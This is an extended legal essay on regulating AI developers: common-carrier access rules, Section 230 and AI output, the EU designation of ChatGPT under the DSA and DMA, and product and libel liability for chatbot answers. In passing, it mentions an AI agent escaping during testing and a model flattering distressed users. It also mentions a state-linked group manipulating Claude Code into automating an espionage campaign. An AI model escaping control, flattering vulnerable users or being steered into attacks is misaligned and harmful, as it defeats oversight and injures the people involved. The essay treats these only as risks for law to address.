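The attempt drew support from a case about Donald Trump's Twitter account. While president, Trump had blocked several users, who then sued. By the time the case reached the U.S. Supreme Court, he had left office and Twitter had banned him, so the justices dismissed it as moot. Justice Thomas (2021), in *Biden v. Knight First Amendment Inst. at Columbia Univ*, agreed but wrote separately to suggest that common carrier law might limit a platform's right to exclude people.

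Thomas noted that scholars disagree about what justifies the duty. Some require substantial market power, while others think it is enough that a company opens its doors to the public. He admitted that a third test, whether a business is "of public interest", was hardly helpful because it describes most things. He based his own argument on history, noting that legislatures had long regulated communications networks much like traditional carriers and had sometimes given them immunity from certain lawsuits in exchange. He also pointed to public accommodations law, which covers businesses such as places of amusement that serve the public without carrying anything. Public accommodations law may fit AI better because it avoids the question of who wrote the reply.

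Thomas thought this history might save modern access rules from strict review under the First Amendment's protection of free speech, especially if the rules did not force a company to endorse a message. The law professor Eric Goldman called the passage "bone-chilling" in his blog post *Deconstructing Justice Thomas’ Pro-Censorship Statement in Knight First Amendment v. Trump*. In *Justice Thomas's Misguided Concurrence on Platform Regulation*, Szóka and Barthold (2021) thought the argument weak but saw that it was already changing the debate on the political right.

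Florida passed a law restricting large platforms from banning political candidates. The same year, Texas barred platforms with more than 50 million monthly American users from removing or demoting posts because of the viewpoint they expressed, and legislators called the largest platforms common carriers in the law's findings. Reid (2024) observed that legislators used the carrier label to try to exempt such laws from the First Amendment scrutiny that rules about editorial decisions usually face. One federal appeals court blocked most of the Florida law, and another upheld the Texas law.

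In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court set aside both judgments and told the lower courts to look at everything the laws covered, which might include direct messages and payment services as well as news feeds. Writing for the majority, Justice Kagan also gave guidance that a platform engages in expression when it selects and orders posts according to its own content standards, and that a state may not interfere merely because it wants a different balance of views. The majority did not decide whether platforms are common carriers, but under its guidance, calling a platform one does little to justify a law that regulates a curated feed.

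*Moody* left open the questions closest to AI. The majority said it was not dealing with feeds whose algorithms respond only to users' behaviour and apply no content standards. In a separate opinion, Justice Barrett asked whether anyone makes an expressive choice when a platform's owners tell a language model to remove "hateful" posts and the model decides which posts those are. A developer that trains a model to follow written principles has made choices about content, so it can argue that it resembles the platforms in Justice Kagan's majority opinion. Opponents can respond that nobody chose any particular reply. *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* (Thayer, 2026) claims that *Moody* and other recent rulings significantly weaken chatbots' First Amendment defence, especially against child safety measures. *Moody* decided nothing about chatbots, so it supports this claim only to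 the extent that it left these questions open.

### Ohio's case against Google

Ohio tried to reach the same result without a statute. In June 2021 its attorney general, Dave Yost, asked a court to declare Google Search a common carrier under the state's common law. He complained that Google ranked results to benefit its own business. In May 2022 a judge refused to dismiss the suit, a decision Yost's office celebrated in *AG Yost Gets First-Of-Its-Kind Court Decision in Google Lawsuit* (2022). But in August 2025 the trial court ruled for Google, finding that the search business neither transports property nor holds itself out as providing results indifferently, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Beats Ohio AG’s Suit to Regulate Search as Public Utility* (2025).

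At the appeal hearing in April 2026, Presiding Judge Andrew King noted that ChatGPT and Gemini also answer users' queries and wondered whether a win for Ohio could expose their makers to regulation, as Bloomberg Law's *Ohio’s Bid to Regulate Google Faces State Appeals Court Pushback* (2026) reported. On June 8, he and two colleagues ruled for Google.

The judgment, as The Volokh Conspiracy excerpts it, distinguishes transmitting a query from returning results. Even if Google had a duty to transmit queries fairly, Ohio was complaining about the results page, which Google had assembled by its own ranking and filtering. The court called this "curation and synthesis, not carriage", whereas a carrier does not create what it carries. The court also had trouble imagining a remedy, because carrier law traditionally asks whether a price is reasonable and Google charges searchers nothing. It accepted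 that Google has enormous influence, but said that *Munn* allows legislatures to respond to such power and does not authorise judges to invent carrier status for a new technology. It warned that a duty to carry or rank results would also raise First Amendment problems.

The reasoning about cargo applies more strongly to a chatbot, since a search page at least links to other people's work. The reasoning about price does not apply to model access, because a court could compare the price one customer is charged with what others pay. No further appeal had come to light by early December 2026, and Yost has left office. *Google Search Isn't a Common Carrier (duh)* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, guesses that Yost's successors will not pursue the case and half-jokingly predicts a second round of litigation about AI answers.

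Ohio wanted to control the output of a search engine. A law could instead regulate only who may buy access to a model, at what price and at what speed, and not regulate the model's output. Such a law would conflict less directly with *Moody*, although a developer could still object if the law made its model write things the developer didn't want it to write.

### Four refusals under a "reasonable terms" rule

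Ramzanali and Rajan have drafted a rule of this narrower kind, with wording modelled on the Communications Act. It forbids "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" between similarly situated customers in matters such as price, access, speed and reliability. Developers could still sell different tiers of service, but they would have to publish their prices and their policies for denying service. The draft covers anyone who offers a "foundation model", with no minimum size, and defines that term so loosely that it would include an ordinary spam filter. Congress has not passed it, but it is specific enough to test against real refusals.

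A developer should still be able to refuse a customer who asks how to make a pathogen spread more easily, because it would refuse anyone who asked, and a carrier may decline a type of business it never accepts. Ramzanali and Rajan say they want exceptions for unlawful activity and for misuse that creates security risks, but their clause provides only that nothing in the law requires a provider to "protect against malicious, deceptive, fraudulent, or illegal activity". The draft needs to be corrected because, read literally, this clause frees the provider from a duty to guard against misuse but does not permit it to refuse.

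A vaccine laboratory with the same question is a harder case. If the developer has already approved one laboratory, the next can argue that it is similarly situated. The developer could defend a refusal by pointing to published criteria, such as having a biosafety committee and a named scientist who takes responsibility, but it would struggle to defend an unexplained judgment about each applicant.

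The most doubtful of the four cases is a rival that wants to buy millions of answers and train its own model on them. A ban on this mainly affects rivals, and refusing rivals is what Ramzanali and Rajan most want to stop. They say that Anthropic could not have cut off Windsurf under their rule. But Windsurf was reselling Claude's work to programmers, whereas this customer wants to build a substitute for the model, so the developer can argue that the two are not similarly situated. A ban on bulk copying would have a reasonable chance of being allowed if it also covered companies in which the developer had invested, but a refusal to let the rival's engineers use the model for everyday coding would not. Regulators would have reason to be suspicious, because AT&T fought for decades to keep other companies' equipment off its telephone network, until an FCC decision in 1968.

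Excluding a user for abuse is easier to defend. If someone has used the model to run scams, the developer can cite the conduct and a published rule. Ramzanali and Rajan themselves accept limits on identified spammers. The developer could not rely on a clause like the one Thomas found in Twitter's terms, which allowed removal "at any time for any or no reason". Users could also challenge a permanent ban for one minor breach or a ban for lawful political material. The developer would need to keep evidence and probably offer an appeal.

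The last customer is in a restricted country. If sanctions or export controls forbid the sale, the developer must refuse. The draft does not require it to serve anyone on a sanctions list or companies "controlled by a foreign adversary". That phrase comes from the 2024 law aimed at TikTok, and includes firms based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea and firms in which owners from those countries hold at least 20%. Some developers might also refuse to serve a country that no law restricts, perhaps because compliance there is expensive. The Communications Act forbids undue preference for any "locality", but Ramzanali and Rajan left that word out of their draft, so an AI developer could defend this refusal more easily than a telephone company could.

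### Who decides what is dangerous

Advocates of common carriage argue that a few companies should not choose who may use a general tool. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) compares access to these models with access to electricity, and warns that anyone excluded could be at a great economic disadvantage. It also notes that EU law already lets national regulators impose access requirements on communications networks. Ramzanali and Rajan cite a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together took 88% of businesses' spending on model access. A telegraph company could not turn away a newspaper because it disliked the editor, and a developer has at least as much power over a start-up that depends on its model. Governments depend on developers too, as shown by the Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses" of the models it buys.

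Windsurf's experience only partly supports this argument. Some frustrated users left for competitors after the cut-off, and five days is little time to replace a supplier. But Windsurf later let its users choose from more than twenty models, and another company bought it. A customer refused by one developer can usually go to another. The argument for a legal duty would be much stronger if all the leading developers refused the same customer.

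The safety objection is that a carrier has to serve customers by default, and serving the wrong one can do serious harm. Ramzanali himself told the Senate about a Chinese state-linked group that manipulated Anthropic's Claude Code into automating most of an espionage campaign against 30 targets. A developer has to judge such customers quickly and on little evidence. If every mistaken refusal could lead to a claim for damages, developers would have a reason to refuse less often. Congress could protect refusals made in good faith, but then a developer could cite safety to justify an anticompetitive refusal, and a start-up might fail before anyone disproved the claim. Ramzanali wants mandatory government testing of models before release alongside non-discrimination, but while testing can find dangerous abilities, it can't identify which customers will misuse them.

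Supporters of carriage can reply that carriers have always been allowed to refuse dangerous goods. In 1866 a leaking crate of nitroglycerine exploded in San Francisco while employees of the carrier Wells, Fargo were opening it. The U.S. Supreme Court held in 1872 that the company had not been negligent, because nobody there had reason to suspect what was inside. The Court reasoned that a carrier did not have to inspect every package but could refuse one whose contents aroused suspicion.

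This reply is weaker than it sounds, because modern American railways must generally carry hazardous cargo if the shipper follows federal safety rules. In 2009 their federal regulator told Union Pacific to quote prices for moving chlorine from Utah to Texas and Louisiana, even though the railway argued that buyers had nearer suppliers and the trip was an unnecessary risk. The regulator therefore decides which dangers are acceptable, even if the carrier disagrees.

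Carriage could work for AI on similar terms, with an outside authority listing the requests that developers must refuse and those they must accept. The list would be hard to write. Chlorine is equally hazardous whoever ships it, but the same question about a virus can come from a vaccine laboratory or from someone planning an attack. A patient attacker can also split a project into questions that each look harmless. Developers can at least read a request before the model answers it, whereas Wells, Fargo could not see into a sealed crate. But that knowledge would make it hard to also give developers the carrier's traditional freedom from responsibility.

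## Platforms: immunity in the United States, risk duties in Europe

Since 1996, American platforms have had much of a common carrier's freedom from responsibility without its duty to serve everyone. In the United States, being classed as a platform mainly protects a company from lawsuits over content that others supplied, while in the EU it mainly brings duties, which grow with the number of users. Frontier developers would therefore prefer to be classed as platforms in the United States but not in the EU, though so far they have had little success in either.

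### What Section 230 protects

Before 1996, if an online service removed offensive posts, some American courts held it liable for the ones it missed, which gave services a reason not to moderate at all. Congress responded with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Subsection (c)(1) bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that came from "another information content provider". If someone libels a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the author but not Facebook.

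The law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta From Claims That Instagram’s Design Features Injure Children* lists three things a defendant must show to get Section 230 immunity: it provides or uses an interactive computer service, the claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of the information, and another information content provider supplied that information. A chatbot company can probably show the first, and an ordinary libel claim satisfies the second, but the third is difficult to show.

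The statute defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. Because of the words "in part", a service can be the legal author of some of the content it provides and only the host of the rest. *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (Goldman, 2026) describes a suit against LiveRamp, a data company, over dossiers on individuals. The court treated LiveRamp as the information content provider of the dossiers, although some of the content on its marketplace came from users. A chatbot's summary of everything on the web about a person looks rather like one of those dossiers.

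In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit set a test for how much help counts as "development". Roommates.com matched people who had rooms with people who wanted them. Users had to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, and the site filtered listings by the answers. Two housing groups argued that this broke anti-discrimination law. The court held that a service loses its protection if it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality of the conduct". Roommates.com had written the questions and made users answer them, so Section 230 did not protect that part of the site, though it did protect an open comments box where users could write whatever they liked.

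Roommates.com won anyway four years later, when the court decided that the housing laws do not govern the choice of a roommate. A company that loses Section 230 protection still has all its other defences.

### Quoting, summarising and inventing

Suppose a user asks a chatbot about a builder called Jones. A local newspaper's website contains two sentences: a customer accused Jones of taking a deposit and disappearing, and the police decided not to bring charges. The accusation is false.

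If the chatbot finds the page and quotes both sentences, Section 230 probably protects the developer, because the newspaper supplied the information. The model selected the passage, but courts have long treated selection as part of the publishing that the section covers.

A summary is harder to classify. If the chatbot writes that a customer says Jones vanished with a deposit and that no charges followed, the wording is the chatbot's but the false accusation came from the newspaper. The developer can cite *Roommates.com* to argue that rewording added nothing to the illegality. Jones can argue from the statute that whoever writes a sentence is at least partly responsible for creating it. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (August 2026) still treated protection for AI summaries as a question courts had not settled. The developer's argument seems better for a faithful summary, since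 Section 230 exists to direct lawsuits at the source of an accusation.

The protection fails if a careless summary changes the meaning of its source. The judges in *Roommates.com* gave the example of an editor who deletes "not" from a message saying that someone did not steal an artwork. Although the editor has written nothing, the deletion turns an innocent message into a libel, so the editor loses the protection. A model that turns "accused of taking" into "took" does much the same thing. Protection is therefore hard to predict, since it could depend on a single word in one of millions of summaries.

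Finally, the chatbot might write that Jones was convicted of fraud in 2019, a claim that appears on no website. Nobody else provided that information, so the third condition fails. Developers could reply that a model only recombines text that other people wrote. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot*, written by a lawyer for a plaintiff suing Google over similar fabrications, answers with law professor Eugene Volokh's point that people also build sentences from words they have met before, and this does not excuse them from libel. The point is convincing because the test is who supplied the accusation, and only the model supplied this one.

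### Rulings on generative AI

The plaintiffs in *Bouck v. Meta* lost money on a Chinese penny stock after seeing fraudulent ads on Facebook and Instagram. They alleged that the scammers had used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that takes an advertiser's message and generates more text, images and videos around it. In March 2026, Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in California, refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. He accepted that the tool would not have produced the wording without the scammers' "inspiration", but wrote that "that language is still the creation of Meta". *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) suggests that the decision could be read to mean that the section covers only output that repeats existing material word for word. On that reading, even a faithful summary would be unprotected. But Seeborg was assuming, as judges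 do at that stage, that the plaintiffs' account was true, and the tool had allegedly written some of the lies itself.

On the same day, Seeborg dismissed a companion case, *Suddeth v. Meta*, under Section 230. It involved a similar fraud, but these plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread ads the scammers wrote themselves. The main difference between the two cases was who wrote the ads.

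Despite the plaintiffs' earlier victory, Seeborg dismissed the *Bouck* suit in June. He accepted Meta's argument that if the company had helped write the false statements, this was really a securities fraud case, which a federal statute barred the plaintiffs from bringing under state law.

A company does not lose Section 230 protection merely because it uses AI. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), according to Crowell & Moring, the same California court held that X kept its protection when it used AI to moderate posts. Appeals courts disagree about whether Section 230 covers recommendations. The Third Circuit held in 2024 that it did not cover TikTok's recommendation of a dangerous "Blackout Challenge" video to a child, whereas other circuits have protected similar features. An assistant that recommends other people's videos or articles could therefore have less protection in Pennsylvania than in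 California.

Google did not raise Section 230 in its motion to dismiss one of the most prominent AI libel cases. The activist Robby Starbuck sued the company in Delaware over false statements that its AI had produced about him, including invented criminal convictions. Google moved to dismiss on three grounds, all about the elements of libel, and Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, denied the motion in July. Google could have tactical reasons for leaving Section 230 out, but the omission fits the prevailing view among specialists. Volokh discussed why the section does not cover AI-generated content in Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026). Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, agrees that chatbots fall outside it, according to Brown, in *Does Section 230 Protect AI*. Justice Gorsuch made a similar but nonbinding remark during a Supreme Court hearing, as GZERO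 Media's *Section 230 won’t be a savior for generative AI* reported.

Some lawyers expect courts to read Section 230 more generously. Collin Walke, a data-privacy lawyer quoted by Fortune (2025), thought courts would keep extending it as far as they could, and pointed to decisions that excuse companies whose algorithms are "content neutral". Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill to deny AI companies this immunity, but Senator Ted Cruz objected and the Senate did not pass it.

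The neutral-tool argument is strongest when the user supplies most of the content. *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (Miller, 2026) reports that three teenagers from Tennessee sued xAI in March 2026, alleging that its chatbot Grok had turned photos of them into sexual images. A user had to provide a photo and ask for the change, so xAI has a stronger argument than Google has over an invented conviction. Under *Roommates.com*, the argument should still fail if the allegations are true, because the model made innocent photos sexual.

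### A defence, but not an immunity from suit

Section 230 now gives less protection even to companies that qualify for it. On August 10, 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled on appeals by Meta and TikTok in litigation that combines thousands of lawsuits over the effects of social media on young people. The trial judge had rejected part of Meta's Section 230 defence, and Meta wanted to appeal before the case ended. Federal courts allow such early appeals when the defence is a true immunity from suit, because a right to avoid trial is lost once the trial has taken place.

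In *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, reproduced by FindLaw, Judge Nguyen held that Section 230 is only a defence to liability, not an immunity from suit. Meta relied on the section's provision that "no cause of action may be brought" under inconsistent state laws. Nguyen read those words as a rule about which laws prevail, and noted that Congress writes explicitly when it wants to spare a defendant from trial. She called the court's own earlier uses of the phrase "immunity from suit" loose and not binding. The Tenth Circuit had reached the same result in 2016.

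Cope (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that the ruling would make it harder for large and small services to end such suits early. Mike Masnick made a related criticism in Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026). In *Roommates.com*, the same court had warned that websites could face "death by ten thousand duck-bites" if they had to fight every claim to the end. A small forum that cannot afford years of litigation may delete lawful posts to avoid being sued.

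The critics are right about the cost, though trial judges can still dismiss a weak case at the start, as Seeborg did in *Suddeth*. The change affects companies that fail to get a case dismissed early. They usually have to hand over documents, question witnesses and go to trial before an appeals court considers the defence. AI developers are likely to face this often, because a court may need evidence about whether a sentence came from a web page, the user or the model. Section 230 now gives them a partial defence that may not succeed until late in a case.

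### The European exemption

European law also protects platforms, but less broadly. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) exempts a hosting service from liability for users' illegal content if the service does not know about the content or removes it promptly after learning of it.

Google tried to use this exemption in the Munich case about its AI Overviews. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* reports that the overviews linked two publishers to fraud and subscription traps. Some of the claims appeared in none of the pages Google cited. The publishers complained in early February 2026, but a search eight days later still returned much the same text. In May the court refused to treat Google as a passive host of content its own system had generated. It added that the publishers would otherwise have had nobody to sue, since the cited websites had not made those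 claims. The ruling is a preliminary injunction, and Google said it would appeal, according to DW's Connor.

The Munich judges therefore reached roughly the same result on invented facts that Section 230 would give. The larger difference between the two systems is that Europe imposes duties on big platforms even when nobody has sued them.

### ChatGPT as a search engine

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the DSA. The threshold is an average of 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. According to the Commission's announcement, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox had all declared numbers above it. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) noted in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that OpenAI had reported 159.1 million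 users of ChatGPT's search function, more than three times the threshold.

Under the DSA, a service counts as a search engine if people can use it to search "in principle, all websites", whatever format the results take. This covers services that return a list of links and those where a model reads the linked pages and writes a paragraph. In 2023, when ChatGPT was about to gain web access, Vermeulen and Lemoine argued for classifying the second kind as search engines.

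The duties depend on how many users a service has, not on what a model can do. A developer that sells mainly to businesses may never reach 45 million users, however capable its models are. If another company builds a popular search service on the developer's model, the duties would normally fall on that company.

From January 2027 OpenAI must meet the following duties, on top of the general rules for search engines.

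- Risk assessment. At least once a year, and before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect, OpenAI must assess the "systemic risks" of its service. In the DSA this phrase means a list of harms to society, including the spread of illegal content and damage to fundamental rights, elections, public security, minors and users' mental health.
- Mitigation. It must take reasonable and effective measures against the risks it finds, for instance by changing the design of the service or testing its algorithms.
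- Audit. It must pay for an independent audit every year.
- Researcher access. Approved researchers can request internal data to study these risks. Other researchers, including those at non-profit groups, have a right to data that is publicly accessible on the service.
- Advertising archive. It must publish a searchable record of the ads it shows, with who paid for them and whom they targeted. OpenAI had announced the expansion of ads in ChatGPT across Europe a few weeks before the designation.

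Researchers may find the access rules less useful for ChatGPT than for social networks, because its answers usually go to one person, while social network posts are often public. Researchers can ask ChatGPT their own questions, but they would need internal data to learn what it tells worried teenagers, and privacy law will limit how much of that data OpenAI can share. Questions about sources are easier to study from outside. The non-profit AlgorithmWatch is already using the rules for approved researchers to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites.

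The Commission supervises these duties itself. It can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, or up to 1% for supplying misleading information, and it can add daily penalties for continued non-compliance. A developer with a turnover of $40 billion could be fined up to $2.4 billion. Actual fines may be much smaller. The Commission imposed the first DSA fine, of €120 million, on X in December 2025, partly for a defective advertising archive and for failing to give researchers access to public data. Users who suffer damage from a breach can also claim compensation.

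Designation as a very large search engine gives OpenAI no new protection. The designation applies to the service as a whole, while a court applies the liability exemption to a particular piece of content. OpenAI can therefore have all the duties that come with the designation and still be liable for a fabricated sentence in ChatGPT's output.

### Chat that never searches

Much of what people do with ChatGPT involves no web search, as when a user asks it to rewrite a letter, explain an equation or talk through a divorce. Vermeulen and Lemoine say that the 159.1 million search users are only part of ChatGPT's European audience, and that the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service". The designation names ChatGPT without separating its functions, so it is unclear whether the duties extend to ordinary chat.

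OpenAI could argue that the duties for ChatGPT should cover only its search functions, because the Commission designated Snapchat as a very large platform for its social networking functions, not its private messaging. The duties would then not cover some of the harms that most worry the public, such as those from a teenager's long conversations about self-harm, even though the Commission's list includes risks to minors and mental well-being.

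Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest a way around this. Article 34(1) of the DSA requires a company to assess risks from its service "and its related systems", and the chat function could be such a system. The argument has some force because chat and search share a model, a screen and usually a conversation. ChatGPT can also start a search on its own halfway through an exchange, and it would be odd if the legal duties applied to one answer but not the next.

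But a "related system" sounds like something that supports the main service, such as the software that ranks results or chooses ads, and chat is the larger part of ChatGPT. If the Commission can regulate chat as a system related to search, the definition of a search engine no longer does much to limit which services it can regulate. A court might accept the argument for the parts that chat and search share, including the model and its safety filters, but reject it for conversations that don't involve a web search.

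Designating only the search function would still subject much of OpenAI's work to scrutiny. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the duty to assess risks should in any case cover how OpenAI designs its model, from training data to the ranking of output, because these choices affect what search users read. If an assessor finds that the model flatters distressed users when it searches, it probably does the same in chat. The Commission could also try to designate the chat function separately, but it would first have to explain how a law about intermediaries applies to a service that composes its own answers.

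### Overlap with the AI Act

OpenAI's most capable models also fall under the EU's AI Act. In that Act, "systemic risk" means large-scale harm from a model, so an assessment under one law does not automatically satisfy the other.

Legislators foresaw some duplication between the AI Act and the DSA when a model is embedded in a very large platform or search engine. The Act's recital on such models, which guides interpretation but creates no duties, presumes that a company that manages its risks under the DSA has met the corresponding duties of the AI Act, unless significant risks appear that the DSA does not cover.

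The exception matters a great deal for frontier developers. The DSA covers the risk of election misinformation in search answers, and one assessment could reasonably satisfy both laws. It also covers the public security risk from a model that helps someone design a pathogen, but the danger is the same if the person reaches the model through another company's software, where OpenAI's search duties do not apply. An agent that escapes during testing involves no search user. Regulation of those two dangers has to come mostly from the AI Act, since the DSA regulates services that people in Europe already use.

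### Gatekeepers

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) addresses economic power by imposing rules on "gatekeepers", large companies that businesses depend on to reach customers. It has no category for generative AI, but it covers search engines, and Vermeulen and Lemoine think that a gatekeeper designation for ChatGPT "no longer looks far-fetched". The law presumes a company is a gatekeeper if it meets three conditions.

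- Size: annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one. The company must also offer the same service in at least three member states.
- Reach: at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.
- Durability: that reach in each of the last three financial years.

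Investors value OpenAI at several times the DMA's €75 billion threshold. Reach is not an obstacle either, because the DMA counts every business whose website a search engine indexes as a business user. The obstacle is durability, because OpenAI launched ChatGPT search in late October 2024. The earliest year that could count is 2025, so the presumption could not arise before the end of 2027. The Commission can act sooner if a market investigation shows that a company has an entrenched position or will foreseeably have one soon. It could also try to classify ChatGPT as a virtual assistant, another service on the DMA's list. That category might cover the chat functions that the search category leaves out.

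A designation would impose duties similar to those in utility and carrier law. OpenAI could not rank its own products above a rival's in search results, and it would have to give businesses access to its search engine on fair terms. It would need users' consent to combine their personal data from search with data from its other services. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeated breaches.

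Gatekeepers must also offer rival search engines anonymised data on what people search for and click on. This duty might hurt OpenAI if it were a gatekeeper, but OpenAI might also benefit as a rival of Google, which already has the duty. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify what Google must share and whether AI chatbot providers are entitled to the data.

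## Publishers or product makers: responsibility for what a model says

A developer that cannot use Section 230 for text its model wrote may still claim the protections of a publisher. American law lets publishers choose their content freely and generally makes them pay for harm only if they were at fault. If the developer is instead treated as a product maker, it can owe damages for injuries caused by a defective product even if it took all reasonable care.

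The First Amendment protects a publisher's choices about what to print and what to leave out. In 1974, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that required newspapers to print replies from political candidates they had attacked. Publishers still owe damages for defamation, a false statement of fact that harms someone's reputation. But a private person who sues generally has to show that the publisher was at least negligent. A public figure has to show "actual malice", meaning the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

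Product liability requires a defect, which may be a departure from the maker's specification, an unsafe design, or inadequate warnings. *Fluor Corp. v. Jeppesen & Co.* (1985), a California Court of Appeal decision, sets out two ways to prove a design defect in that state. The plaintiff can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or that the design caused the injury, in which case the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Under the second test, a jury could compare a developer's model with a safer one the developer might have built.

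### The mushroom guide and the flight charts

American courts faced the same choice between publisher and product maker in lawsuits over printed information. In 1988 two people picked and ate wild mushrooms after checking them against *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. Both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued the American publisher, Putnam, which had bought finished copies from a British firm and had neither written nor edited the book.

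In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit ruled for the publisher, reasoning that a book's paper and print may be a product but its ideas are not. Judge Sneed feared that liability without fault would stop people from writing about anything that might injure a reader. The plaintiffs proposed an exception for books that teach dangerous activities, but he doubted that courts could draw such a line. He also held that a publisher has no duty to check an author's facts. The publisher didn't have to print a warning either, since it would need to check the facts to know what to warn about.

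Several courts had treated pilots' charts differently. They held Jeppesen, a company that produced charts for approaching airports in poor visibility, to the rules for manufacturers. The first case, which Quimbee's *Aetna Casualty & Surety Co. v. Jeppesen & Co.* summarises, followed a crash near Las Vegas that killed everyone on board. The chart's figures were correct, but it showed the approach from above and from the side at different scales. In the Second Circuit's *Saloomey v. Jeppesen & Co.* (1983), the chart wrongly showed that a West Virginia airport had a full instrument landing system. An off-duty airline pilot flying with his father and six-year-old son hit a ridge near the airport. The jury awarded $1.5 million to the pilot's estate and $5,000 to the boy's.

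In *Fluor*, a company jet crashed into Johnson Hill, near an airport in upstate New York, on a snowy night in 1972. The hill rises to 2,257 feet, but Jeppesen's chart left it out and showed a neighbouring hill of 1,991 feet. The jet hit Johnson Hill at about 2,140 feet, high enough to clear the hill on the chart. The jury blamed the crew and found no negligence by Jeppesen. But the appeal court ordered a new trial because the trial judge had not let the jury consider strict liability, under which the chart could be defective however careful its makers had been.

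Sneed explained the difference by comparing a chart to a compass, which is a technical tool, and the mushroom guide to a book about how to use a compass. He thought software that "fails to yield the result for which it was designed" might also count as a tool. His distinction explains the results better than the reasoning in *Saloomey*, where the judges stressed that Jeppesen mass-produced its charts instead of drawing them up for individual clients. Publishers mass-produce books too. But Sneed's distinction is slight, since someone who compares a mushroom with a picture is also using the guide as a tool.

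### What a chatbot's answer resembles

If a user sends a chatbot a photo of a mushroom and asks whether it is edible, the reasons for protecting Putnam fit the developer poorly, even though the reply may read like a page of the encyclopedia. Putnam passed on other people's ideas, and *Winter* did not protect the authors, but a chatbot's reply has no separate author whom the user could sue. A developer also tests and adjusts its model before release, while Putnam bought a finished book.

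The chart is the better comparison when a task has a correct result and the user will predictably act on it without checking. Converting a child's dose from one unit to another fits that description, but advising someone on whether to leave a marriage doesn't, because nobody can say what the correct output would be. The same model does both, so a court that put all chatbots in one category would get many cases wrong. It would do better to ask what the user was relying on the model to do.

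Developers can also argue that they provide a service, since a chatbot writes each answer for one person and *Saloomey* excluded information supplied under "individually-tailored service arrangements" from the category of products. This argument is weak, because no employee does the tailoring and the same software serves millions of customers. In *Brocklesby v. United States*, Jeppesen argued that the defect in its chart lay in data from the Federal Aviation Administration, but the court still classed the chart as a product, according to Spatial Law (2008). A developer that blames errors on its training data could expect a similar answer.

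A lawsuit that began in 2026 closely parallels the mushroom case. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that a Florida pastor sued OpenAI in California, alleging that inaccurate medical advice from ChatGPT, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to put off treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. If he had read the advice in a book, *Winter* would be a serious obstacle to a claim against the publisher.

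### Libel by chatbot

In the first American libel case against an AI developer to reach a judgment, the court treated the developer much like a publisher. In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. ChatGPT invented a complaint accusing the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling the group's money. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* recounts that the court refused to dismiss the case, without explaining why, but that Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, before trial.

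She gave three independent reasons, which *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes at length.

- A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. He had seen several warnings, knew that ChatGPT invented things, and established within 90 minutes that this accusation was false.
- Walters had not shown fault. He argued that it was negligent to release a model that was known to make things up. Cason replied that this would be strict liability under another name, because no amount of care could have satisfied it. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) had called Walters a nationally known public figure, and she agreed, so he also needed to prove actual malice. His lawyers did not rebut an expert who described OpenAI's efforts against errors as industry-leading.
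- Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual damage.

Goldman observed that if a disclaimer is enough to defeat a claim, lawsuits of this kind will fail. He also worried that a company as large as OpenAI sets the industry standard by which courts judge it. But *Walters v. OpenAI* is a weak precedent for developers, because the only person who read the accusation soon rejected it. Tedone (2026), in *One year on what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, expects disclaimers to carry less weight as people come to trust chatbots at work and at home. A developer cannot easily advertise a model as good enough for professional research and also argue that no reasonable person would believe its output.

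Starbuck's case against Google is harder for the developer. According to Claims Journal (2026), Starbuck alleges that Google's Bard spread false accusations of sexual assault against him, linked him to the white supremacist Richard Spencer and offered arguments for executing him. Google responded that Starbuck had not identified anyone who saw and believed these statements, and that he had not shown actual malice. Adams refused to dismiss the case in July 2026, calling it "a new frontier for defamation law", but Starbuck still has to prove his allegations.

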